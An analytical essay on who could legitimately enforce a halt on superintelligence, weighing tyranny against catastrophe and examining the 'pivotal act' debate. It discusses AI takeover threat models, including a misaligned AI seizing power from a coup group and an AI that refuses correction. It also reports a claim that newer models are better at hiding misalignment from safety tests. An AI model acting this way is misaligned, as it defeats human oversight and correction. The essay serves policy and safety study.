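A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let *c* be the yearly risk of catastrophe without enforcement, and *r* the risk that remains with it. Let *a* and *b* be the yearly risks of a lasting power grab with and without enforcement. Finally, let *v* be how bad such a power grab is compared with the catastrophe, so that *v* = 1 means equally bad. The expected harm each year is *r* + *av* with enforcement and *c* + *bv* without it. Enforcement is better when

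(*a* − *b*)*v* < *c* − *r*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that enforcement cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.4% and raises the yearly risk of a power grab from 0.2% to 1%. It then removes 0.6 percentage points of one risk and adds 0.8 points of the other, so it is worthwhile if *v* is below 0.75. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe should support this enforcer, and someone who thinks it is 90% as bad should oppose it. Other invented numbers give very different answers:

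| Assumption | *c* | *r* | *a* | *b* | Enforcement is better if *v* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 0.2% | below 0.75 |
| The enforcer keeps advanced AI for itself | 1% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.2% | below 0.33 |
| Strong safeguards restrain the enforcer | 1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | below 3 |
| Catastrophe is unlikely anyway | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | below 0.13 |
| A race concentrates power more than a halt | 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.5% | any value |

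The last row gives the reply by Scher and colleagues that a halt lowers the risk of tyranny as well as the risk of catastrophe. If they are right, the case for a halt does not depend on how bad tyranny is.

Small yearly risks add up. If the risk of a lasting power grab is 1% a year, the chance of at least one is just under 10% over ten years and about 39% over 50 years (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). Keeping the 50-year figure below 5% would require a yearly risk of about 0.1%. These figures assume that the yearly risk is constant and known. If the enforcer is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 2% yearly risk, the first-year risk is still 1%, but the 50-year figure falls to 32%.

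The danger from a race might instead come all at once, when somebody builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. If an enforcer has a 1% chance of abusing its power each year, the cumulative chance of abuse reaches 10% after about ten and a half years. If the race carries a 50% risk, the enforcer's cumulative risk takes 69 years to match it. Anyone who wants a halt to last for decades therefore needs either to believe the danger from a race is high or to have an enforcer much safer than the one in this example.

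People disagree about all the inputs. Scher and colleagues would set *c* high. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but rejects first-principles arguments that it is inevitable or even probable. Kapoor and Narayanan, who advocate resilience, would probably set *c* much lower and put *r* close to it. If Barnett is right that a ban becomes harder to maintain as computing gets cheaper, *r* would probably rise over the decades.

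Estimates of *a* depend mostly on who the enforcer is and whether it has to obey its own ban. A treaty body with two rival powers on its council needs a separate estimate from a company with the world's only superintelligence. As for *b*, Amodei agrees with Scher and colleagues that AI could produce a dictatorship even without enforcement. People who expect many competitors to keep up with each other would set *b* lower.

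### Permanent tyranny compared with extinction

The remaining input, *v*, is partly a moral judgement. Scher and colleagues say that humanity could probably survive extreme concentrations of power, and they call the loss of control to AI a greater and more irreversible risk, which suggests a value below 1. The usual reason is that people can still hope to overthrow a tyranny. But that hope depends on their having some power of their own, and Amodei thinks that people without powerful AI would find it very difficult to overthrow a government that has it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts both extinction and a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as existential catastrophes. If such a regime also made most people's lives miserable, some would consider it worse than extinction.

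Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has done more than almost anyone to publicise the fear of world government in this debate. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes four lectures in which Thiel linked the Antichrist of Christian prophecy to a one-world state. He predicted that the Antichrist would gain power by constantly talking about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. Thiel named Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the people who "argue for world government to stop science", although Bostrom, as described earlier, does not recommend the surveillance system he imagines.

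In *Apocalypse Now*, an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Thiel says that people should worry about both extinction and a tyrannical one-world state, but "way more" about the one-world state, because no one is worried about it. Someone could accept this argument from neglect while thinking extinction far worse. His other arguments are mostly about how likely tyranny is. A world state would have nothing outside it to check its power and would leave people nowhere to escape to, and preventing dangerous AI might mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". People would normally refuse such surveillance, but they might accept it if they were frightened enough.

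Thiel also thinks that stopping technology would itself lead to tyranny, because people become nastier to each other when the economy stops growing. This argument applies less to the draft treaty, which allows existing AI and new narrow systems.

By July 2026 Thiel had developed the argument further in an essay with Sam Wolfe. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the essay presents worldwide treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums as institutions that a future ruler would need, and AI safety researchers as people who unwittingly help to build them. Lichtenberg objects that this describes almost everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments, and that nobody can discuss a regulation's merits in good faith once its supporters are said to be serving the Antichrist. Thiel's financial interest is a reason for caution, but it does not make the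 argument wrong. A ruler could take over institutions that other people had built for good reasons. The number *a* represents how often that would happen, and the theology does not help to estimate it.

In the 2024 interview, Thiel raises a possibility that the calculation leaves out. He suggests that the one-world state might come first and still fail to prevent the disaster, because "somehow the AI still goes mad". A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* gives a more specific reason to expect this. A small group that uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI with the task, and it cannot easily have people controlling the AI at the same time. A misaligned AI could then take the power for itself. If so, an enforcer that relies on its own advanced AI raises *r* as well as *a*, and a power grab could end in the catastrophe that enforcement was meant to prevent.

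## What would give an enforcer the right to act

An enforcer might have no right to act even if it would prevent more harm than it caused. Similarly, a doctor who is sure an operation would save a patient still needs the patient's permission.

Having the right to act is also different from being popular. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls the right to rule "normative legitimacy" and the widespread belief that an institution has this right "sociological legitimacy". A frightened public might support a company that shuts down its competitors without the right to do so, or hate a treaty body that has the right to inspect them.

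Buchanan and Keohane define the right to rule as requiring that officials be morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations, and that the people subject to those rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. A developer convinced that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be harmless, for example, would still have a reason to respect a legitimate enforcer's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Without such reasons, developers would follow only the limits they agreed with or were afraid to break.

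The word "legitimate" can cause confusion. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that it suggested a "status club", a weapon that the people who run global institutions use against anything they dislike.

A critic who calls an AI enforcer illegitimate might mean that nobody agreed to it, that it judges danger badly, that nobody can hold it to account, or that people are at its mercy. Political philosophers have developed a separate test for each complaint.

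### Consent

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest view of legitimacy, which is that an international body is legitimate if states agreed to create it. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, they argue, so these governments have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. Under that rule, a single government that wanted to build superintelligence could make the enforcer illegitimate by refusing to sign.

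The agreement of democratic governments counts for more, but Buchanan and Keohane do not think it is enough. Consent has to be substantially voluntary, and a weak country has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put even more pressure on small countries, since its members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and could attack those that did forbidden work. Voters also have little influence on an agency's daily decisions when several layers of officials separate them from it, and people in undemocratic countries have no vote.

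Consent can still be indirect. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal count a body as authorised if voters elected it or if an elected body delegated power to it. A private organisation can gain a mandate this way, as the Red Cross did when the Geneva Conventions gave it the task of monitoring humanitarian law. AI companies have no such mandate and represent only themselves. Erman and Furendal doubt that the companies will get one, because states usually delegate authority to organisations with a moral mission.

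An AI project acting alone therefore does badly on consent. A democratic state does better, but only its own citizens chose it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, recounts in Persuasion that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both. The foreigners who lost access had no say in electing that administration.

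### Better judgement

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a "service conception" of authority, on which authorities earn their position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. This view does not start from consent. Its main condition, the normal justification thesis, is that people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they tried to follow the authority than if they did not.

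Every developer already has an overwhelming reason not to kill everyone. Suppose a developer mistakes 5% of dangerous training runs for safe ones, while an inspector who can see every company's results mistakes only 1% and is no more likely to forbid a safe run. The developer would make a fifth as many fatal errors by deferring, so the inspector has authority over that developer. A developer with an error rate of 0.5% would have no reason to defer to the inspector's expertise, but it might still have reason to follow a common rule if its rivals would stop only when everyone did.

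Raz adds a second condition, that deciding the matter correctly must be more important than deciding it for oneself. The question of whether a training run could escape human control seems to meet this condition. The question of whether humanity should ever build superintelligence might not, because people could reasonably want to make that choice themselves even if an expert would choose better. An enforcer could therefore have the authority to inspect training runs for safety but not to decide when the ban should end.

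Some philosophers deny that good judgement is a source of authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. You might save more money by obeying a thrifty neighbour, but that does not entitle the neighbour to give you orders. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz cannot explain why a democratic decision might bind people for reasons other than its good results. A more moderate criticism, which Raz discusses, is that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. If so, expertise alone would not give American inspectors authority over a laboratory in Shenzhen.

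### Fair procedure and accountability

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an enforcer with secret evidence really had better judgement. Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy accounts for this difficulty, though it is meant to be less demanding than full justice or world democracy. They see no worldwide political community that could govern itself democratically, so they ask instead for the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and should broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. Outsiders also need enough information to check all this and to challenge the institution's purpose.

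Accountability, in their analysis, requires standards of conduct, information about whether officials meet them, and the power to penalize those who don't. It also matters who holds this power. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but that has done little for the people its decisions affect. The draft treaty has a similar defect, because its technical body would answer to the United States and China, while a Kenyan researcher whose work it banned would have no comparable way to object.

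Buchanan and Keohane presume that officials who persistently withhold information have something to hide, much as a buyer would distrust a used-car dealer who refused an independent inspection. This presumption would often be unfair to an AI enforcer, which might withhold evidence of a violation because the evidence could reveal how to build the forbidden system. The enforcer would need a way to let outsiders check its evidence without publishing it.

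Buchanan and Keohane wrote mainly about bodies like the WTO, which generally do not use force. An enforcer that could order strikes on data centres should presumably have to meet a higher standard than the one Buchanan and Keohane propose.

Theorists disagree about how much democracy legitimacy requires. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, assume that it requires some minimum of democracy, and conclude that much existing global AI governance falls short. They object to judging governance only by its results, since somebody has to decide which results to aim for. They also think that handing certain decisions to AI would reduce legitimacy, which is a problem for an enforcer that lets its AI decide whom to shut down. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, thinks international institutions can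 have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are undemocratic and nobody agreed to them under fair conditions.

Lefkowitz's position seems more plausible for an inspectorate with narrow powers. Judging an enforcer by its results is harder when the main result is the absence of a catastrophe, because an enforcer that succeeded would look much like one that was never needed.

### Freedom from another's power

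In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) says people are dominated if someone can intentionally interfere with their choices without their permission or control. An enforcer could therefore dominate people even if it never interfered with them. A benevolent despot might protect people from one another and otherwise leave them alone, but they would still be unfree because this would depend only on the despot's goodwill. Likewise, a foreign state, a multinational company or a treaty body can dominate a whole people if it can remove or penalize their options, or deceive them.

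This does not rule out enforcement. Countries are entitled only to freedoms that all of them could enjoy at once, which Pettit calls "sovereign liberties". These do not include the freedom to add unilaterally to global harms such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. Presumably they also exclude building an AI that might kill everyone, so a ban need not take away anything a country had a right to do.

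The enforcer's right to act then depends on who controls it. A state may interfere with its citizens only on terms accepted by everyone who is willing to accept others as equals. If the same idea applies between countries, a government that wanted everyone but itself to stop would have no good claim to help set the terms, and neither would an enforcer that exempted itself from its own ban.

Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test," under which people who lose out should have no reason to blame a hostile or partial will. If inspectors stopped its training run, a company could call that bad luck provided that the same rule had stopped its rivals and the company could help to change the rule. If the inspectors worked for a rival, the company would have good reason to suspect hostility or bias.

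### Where the tests disagree

| Test | One AI project | A state or alliance | Many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None, unless a government delegates power to it | From its own voters, if it is democratic | From member states, though weak ones may have little choice |
| Better judgement | Possibly excellent on technical danger | Good if its intelligence services are | Draws on many experts but may decide too late |
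| Accountability | Poor if it works in secret | To its own courts and parliament, seldom to foreigners | Possible if outsiders get information and can change the terms |
| No domination | Fails if nobody can stop it | Fails for foreigners who cannot resist it | Passes only if the people under the rules share control |

A company might have an aligned superintelligence that is always right about which projects are dangerous, stop only those projects, and otherwise leave everyone alone. On technical questions, such a company would pass Raz's test better than any government could. But it would fail Pettit's test completely, because everyone else would depend on the company never changing its mind.

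The company could give governments a way to switch off its AI. That would reduce the domination, but a government that wanted to build its own superintelligence could then switch off the AI so that it couldn't interfere. A council on which every country could veto an inspection would do well by Pettit's test, because it would dominate hardly anyone, but badly by Raz's, because it might still be debating when a violator finished training.

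Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, warn that control by powerful states and companies could entrench global hierarchies. They favour binding law and want the people affected by AI to have influence over the rules. Their argument seems to support shared enforcement, although a treaty with only two countries on its council would provide only part of what they want.

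None of the candidates clearly passes every test. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of their substantive criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them. It seems sensible to treat all four tests the same way. An enforcer might then have enough legitimacy to inspect data centres but not to bomb them.

### The argument from necessity

Some supporters of enforcement would answer that none of this matters if everyone is about to die, because dead people cannot authorise anything. Authorisation could come afterwards or not at all. One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, who shared Critch's dislike of advocating aggressive action by one group, explained the appeal of this view by saying that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" and that there is no use in leaving the matter to the United Nations if nobody can convince it to care.

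Buchanan and Keohane allow a limited version of the argument. An institution might fail one or two of their substantive criteria and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative and doing without it would be "sufficiently grim". Human extinction would certainly meet the second condition. But they also require reason to believe that the institution has the resources and political will to correct its failings. An emergency could therefore excuse an unaccountable enforcer only if the enforcer was likely to become accountable.

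Necessity also justifies less than an enforcer needs. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think the hiker may do this but should pay the owner afterwards. The hiker does not gain a right to move in, or to decide who else may use the cabin. Similarly, an emergency might justify wrecking one dangerous training run without giving anyone the right to regulate chips for 30 years.

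Whether an enforcer should seek permission before acting depends largely on how much time it has. Insisting on a referendum would be absurd if a forbidden run was going to finish in six days. But an enforcer would need years to train inspectors, trace chips and prepare for attacks, and it could use some of that time to ask for permission. Later approval would count only if people could refuse it. A vote would mean little if nobody could remove the enforcer, or if the enforcer controlled the chatbots voters consulted.

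An enforcer acting without authorisation would also have to decide for itself whether action was necessary. It would typically do so after failing to persuade others, since they could have authorised it if they agreed. The others might be wrong, perhaps because they profit from AI, but their disagreement is still a reason for the enforcer to doubt its conclusion.

The evidence would mostly be forecasts. The enforcer would have to believe that the system would kill everyone, that nothing milder would stop it, and that an attack would succeed without starting a war. If each belief had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51% (0.8<sup>3</sup>). A 51% chance of saving everyone is still worth a great deal, but the claim that everyone would otherwise die would no longer be enough to justify an attack. The enforcer would also have to weigh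 the harm of acting on a mistaken belief.

The most serious difficulty is that rivals could both claim necessity at the same time. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each believe, on good evidence, that the other's AI project will kill everyone. If necessity gives a right to act, each has a right to destroy the other's data centres. Legitimacy is supposed, in part, to give others a reason not to interfere, but neither government has any reason to let the other go ahead. So necessity might excuse either government, but it doesn't establish which of them anyone should obey.

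Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. It would be a similar mistake to assume that a company has the right to be in charge just because it is the only one able to stop a dangerous project.

### Risk imposed without consent

AI developers have not asked for everyone's consent either. In Persuasion, Miotti points out that the heads of the leading companies warn of extinction while trying to build superintelligence. OpenAI's Sam Altman has repeatedly called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet describes OpenAI as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". If the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected number of deaths is about 800 million. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*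 (Erman and Furendal, 2025) suggests that AI development should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. A government that does nothing is not neutral, since it lets a few companies take this risk on everyone's behalf.

The complaint that AI developers impose risks on people without their consent seems justified, even though ordinary life would be impossible if every risk required everyone's consent. Drivers also impose risks on others, but the risk from one driver is tiny, and drivers follow rules that legislatures made. Neither is true of a race to superintelligence. Defenders of AI development can reply that patients would die if a ban delayed new medicines, and that those patients did not consent to the ban.

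It is much less useful for choosing an enforcer. If somebody stores explosives at home, everyone on the street has grounds to complain, but this does not settle which neighbour may search the houses. Anybody may arguably stop a murderer without being appointed, and that could justify sabotaging a project that really was about to kill everyone. However, most of an enforcer's work would affect people who threaten nobody, such as the owner of 17 chips or a researcher who has to report a change of job. An AI project that planned to build superintelligence to stop the others would also first impose the same risk itself.

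The best-known public demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. Miotti names Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen among its supporters, which shows that the idea appeals to people with very different politics.

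The two conditions roughly correspond to the tests of judgement and consent, but they apply to ending the ban. The statement sets no such conditions for starting it and does not name an enforcer. Its supporters could reasonably say that people do not need permission to object to being endangered, but inspections and military strikes would still need a separate mandate.

Someone would also have to decide whose approval counts. If 90% of Americans and 20% of Indians approved of building superintelligence, only about a third of the two populations combined would be in favour.

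## The case for one AI project acting alone

Of the three candidates, a single AI project has the weakest claim to authority. Yet for years some of the people most worried about AI put more hope in such a project than in governments, and wanted it to carry out a pivotal act.

### A deliberately narrow term

In *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He asks readers not to stretch the definition, because people are tempted to argue that whatever they already work on is important.

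Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher applies with a paper on driverless trucks and unemployment, which is much easier to finish than work on controlling a superintelligence. The paper would be one small influence among a great many, even if unemployment does slow growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because the danger from AI would remain.

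Before late 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, such as a misaligned AI taking over. Researchers kept needing a word for the good events alone, so the term now applies only to events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to illustrate what counts as pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones disastrous, and the other cards are lesser AI systems. Humanity keeps dealing until it turns up an ace or a card that stops the game. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that kept anyone from ever drawing an ace, such as a permanent ban on superintelligence, would matter enormously, but it might not be good because it would rule out the red aces too.

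This definition doesn't require force. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs the copies 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people think. Nobody attacks a rival or switches off a computer. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. But if their rivals needed six months to catch up, each researcher would have the equivalent of 5,000 years to work on the problem. That advantage would also give 50 people a great deal of power, so an act could concentrate power without using force.

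### Why a weak act would not be enough

Yudkowsky gives the argument for such an act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It has four steps:

1. Other projects will soon be able to build equally dangerous AI.
2. Persuasion and regulation will not stop all of them in time.
3. Any AI strong enough to stop them is too strong to be safe merely because it is weak.
4. The leading project therefore has to align an AI for one powerful, limited task.

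On the first step, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading AI project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so less and less capable groups gain that ability. If all the large developers held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

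For the second step, he imagines somebody using GPT-4 to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. In his view, that might be nice, but it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He adds that the leaders of some large developers openly disdained all talk of AGI safety.

The third step is the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop the other projects. If one could, people could probably do it already without the AI. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop. The AI therefore has to find methods that its makers could not have found. Yudkowsky argues that such ability can't be confined to one use, just as nobody could build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that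 could stop every other project could also kill everyone, and its makers would have to design it not to. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its operators keep it within its design limits.

His usual example of such a task is "burn all GPUs". He does not recommend it, partly because tiny machines that hunt for chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to align. He expects people to find every real pivotal act outrageous, so he picked one he can honestly deny advocating. The example slightly overstates the power a pivotal act requires. It also gives researchers a way to test any alignment method, by asking whether the method could align an AI able to burn every GPU. Many clever proposals fail this test because the AI would be too weak or the method would not work on a strong enough one.

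Yudkowsky asks for very little safety by ordinary standards. He would accept an AI that could carry out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Hardly any government would knowingly license a project on those terms, which helps to explain why the argument leads to a project that acts without seeking government approval.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no single act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI could advance alignment research, produce convincing evidence of the danger, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. This resembles what others call a pivotal process. His reply doesn't refute the third step, since none of these measures would stop every rival, but he denies that any one measure has to.

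### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that rivals are close behind the leading project, since otherwise it would have no need to hurry, but also that the leader is far enough ahead to defeat all of them and their governments. Both could be true if AI ability jumped suddenly. Christiano thinks such a jump is unlikely, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have transformed research, or caused a disaster by more ordinary means, before any system could easily overpower humanity. If he is right, the leader's rivals would have powerful AI of their own to defend themselves with.

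*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* is a debate about how well the essay had aged. One side pointed out that no sharp jump had come, even though developers already relied heavily on AI for their research. The other side answered that people still had to supervise most of that research, so the jump might be late. AI has taken over more of the work since then, and progress could still accelerate. The claim that rivals would follow quickly looks stronger. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company might catch up in six months, Yudkowsky's estimate of two years was too long.

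The second assumption is that governments will fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used to think so. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said a treaty had seemed so hard to enact and enforce that it had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop others. It changed its mind partly because politicians were more receptive than it had expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it rated every other plan lower.

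MIRI has since moved further in this direction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats an internationally built "off switch" for AI, followed by a halt, as the most viable path, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports an op-ed asking the US government to lead the effort. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be a "sad little consolation prize". No such treaty existed in late 2026, so governments have not yet proved the original assumption wrong. Christiano agrees that countries have often failed at this kind of coordination, even when the stakes were obvious, but he gives coordination much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

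The case for one project acting alone holds only if alignment is difficult but not too difficult. If it were easy, other projects would be less likely to lose control of their AI. If it were very hard, the project acting alone would probably kill everyone with its own AI. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but that nobody is on course to solve it in time and on the first critical attempt. By his account, then, no project can do what the argument requires.

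A participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that Anthropic's own safety reports offered less and less assurance about its models. The company's tests depend partly on models being unable to hide their misalignment, and newer models are better at hiding things.

Anyone who shares all of Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment should prefer a halt, as he now does. The case for acting alone appeals mainly to people who think that a careful project could align its AI but that governments could not organise a halt.

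### Leaving the future open

Critch argues that merely planning such an act makes the world more dangerous. Even if it did not, a few people would be taking control of everyone's future. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, accepts in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) that this would be wrong. He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration carry out the act, but he sees none, so he thinks the task falls to whoever is able to do it.

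Soares proposes that the project should only end the immediate danger, then hand decisions about what comes after to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He thinks it would be a tragedy if any modern society, company or government fixed its morals in place for good, as it would have been if the Romans had.

He is optimistic that a successful project would do this. With the danger over, it would have no reason to rush. Its members would have had to be highly competent and sane, and he thinks such people tend to be willing to give up control. As far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are already trying to avoid imposing their own values.

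A commenter objected that no neutral process exists, because every method of working out what people would want after reflection depends on somebody's choices. Another replied that Soares asks only that the project not favour its own present values over everyone else's. That is a fair standard, but the project would still choose the process, and nobody could overrule the project.

Soares's reasons also concern the character of alignment researchers, but the orders may come from their employers or from the governments those employers answer to. Outsiders would need some assurance that did not depend on trusting any of them.

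A promise is credible if somebody can punish the person who breaks it, or if that person loses the ability to break it. Punishment is hardly possible here, because a project that could stop every rival, including those backed by powerful governments, could probably also defeat anyone who tried to punish it. Christiano points out that the power needed to restrict computers would also let a laboratory dictate "a new world order".

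The project could instead try to give up the ability, by building an AI that does its one task and then shuts down for good. But if Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars is right, the AI would be able to do much more than that task. Only its design would limit it to the task, and its designers could change it or build another. If the AI refused all changes, nobody could correct a mistake in its original instructions.

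The project could give outsiders a veto over anything it did after acting alone. It would have to grant the veto before acting, because afterwards it could refuse. But the outsiders would then know about the plan and could stop it, so the project would no longer be acting alone.

A project might intend to give up its power, and might do so, but it could hardly prove this in advance. Whoever ends the danger by stopping all other projects also has to decide which chips people may own, what research they may do, and for how long.

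### How much time the act would buy

Burning every GPU once would not be enough, because factories could make more. If rebuilding the industry took ten years and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, each new chip could do the work of about 59,000 old ones (3<sup>10</sup>). Researchers would surely make much slower progress without chips to experiment on, but factories would still be making chips again after those ten years.

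To prevent this, the project would have to watch factories and researchers indefinitely. A single act would become ongoing enforcement by one company, which would hold most of the powers the draft treaty gives to governments.

Defenders of the plan can reply that a project able to burn every GPU could also stop people from making new ones. This is probably true, but it conflicts with Soares's promise. If the project destroyed its own chips and AI along with everyone else's, outsiders would have good evidence that it did not intend to rule. It would also be unable to destroy new chips ten years later. It could leave that to governments, but it acted alone because it did not trust them to do it.

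A short delay might be enough if somebody could use it well, as the sped-up researchers might. Thomas Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, doubts that they would use the time they had. In his scenario, an AI permanently removes every outside threat and gives a group of artificially enhanced researchers unlimited time to think. By majority vote, they can launch a second AI that will shape the world's future. Then the most recently enhanced members realise that the procedure has changed their values. These members press for an immediate launch because the others could find out at any moment and take away their votes, even though nobody has properly studied the second AI's goals.

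Such goals can contain terrible flaws that are hard to spot. According to Cederborg, a prominent proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's combined wishes would have given extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and nobody noticed this for years.

One reader objected that, by definition, an action must gain ample time to be a pivotal act. Another pointed out that the fast researchers in Arbital's example count as a pivotal act even though they might fail. Either way, a project could not tell beforehand how much time its act would gain.

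The same pressure could arise among ordinary voters. Cederborg also imagines that launching the second AI requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and that the side with enough votes is slowly losing support. If it had 70% support and lost one percentage point a year, it would have a little over three years to launch, even if the first AI could hold off every rival forever.

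## Why planning to act alone may itself raise the danger

A project that meant to stop all the others would need to hire people, design the attack and keep the plan going as staff changed, before it knew whether its AI could do the job. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that the intention does harm throughout this period, starting the day a developer adopts it. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that this harm alone might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent the act from happening.

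He objects only to AI developers who plan to use their own AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counts breaking, or threatening to break, norms of private property or public communication as force, even if nobody gets hurt. His examples include hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, using tiny robots to wreck hardware, and running automated media campaigns that get competitors closed by legal means. The objection does not apply to the sped-up researchers in Arbital's example, because they attack nobody.

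### What the plan does to the people who hold it

A project that plans to act alone needs staff who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects these staff to struggle to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will then stop wanting to work with the project or support it.

Critch also expects members of such a team to distrust each other. A few friends can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but it weakens as the team grows and people come and go. Sooner or later a new employee says something that sounds like an outsider's opinion, and colleagues start to wonder whether this person will betray the plan. In the later post, Critch imagines a chief executive worrying that developers who will break into other companies for the greater good might one day walk out with their own company's AI on a thumb drive for the same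 reason.

If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can defend themselves. Critch thinks it would then be hard to stop them from acting rashly. This pressure seems the most dangerous of the internal effects, because the same people would have to judge whether their AI was safe enough to use.

Critch gives no cases to support these predictions. Armies and intelligence services employ thousands of people who are willing to break into foreign computers, and most of them stay loyal. But they work under laws and orders, and most of the public accepts that somebody has to do the job. A company that planned to attack its competitors would have neither legal authority nor public acceptance. It would probably lose outside support, as Critch says, but a small and devoted team might hold together better than he expects.

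### Racing and fear

The plan also gives rivals a reason to race. If the winner will shut everyone else down, the losers will have no say over the future and no chance to try their own ideas for making AI safe. This reason applies even to developers who care only about safety, if each believes that its own approach is the sound one.

Planning to act alone may also frighten rivals. Employees leave and talk, so rivals are likely to learn that the project is willing to invade their property. They may fear for their lives even if the plan is to destroy only chips, because the attack could go wrong. They may also fear that the project will destroy the world by mistake. Critch expects frightened people to take more risks to build advanced AI first.

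Their fear would be reasonable. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that early AGI would have to use fairly conventional methods, such as sabotaging existing projects through their software and then monitoring everyone to prevent new ones. Such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict.

Developers also have other reasons to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race of any kind would take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Critch's argument depends on how much a plan to shut others down adds to the existing pressure to race.

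### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

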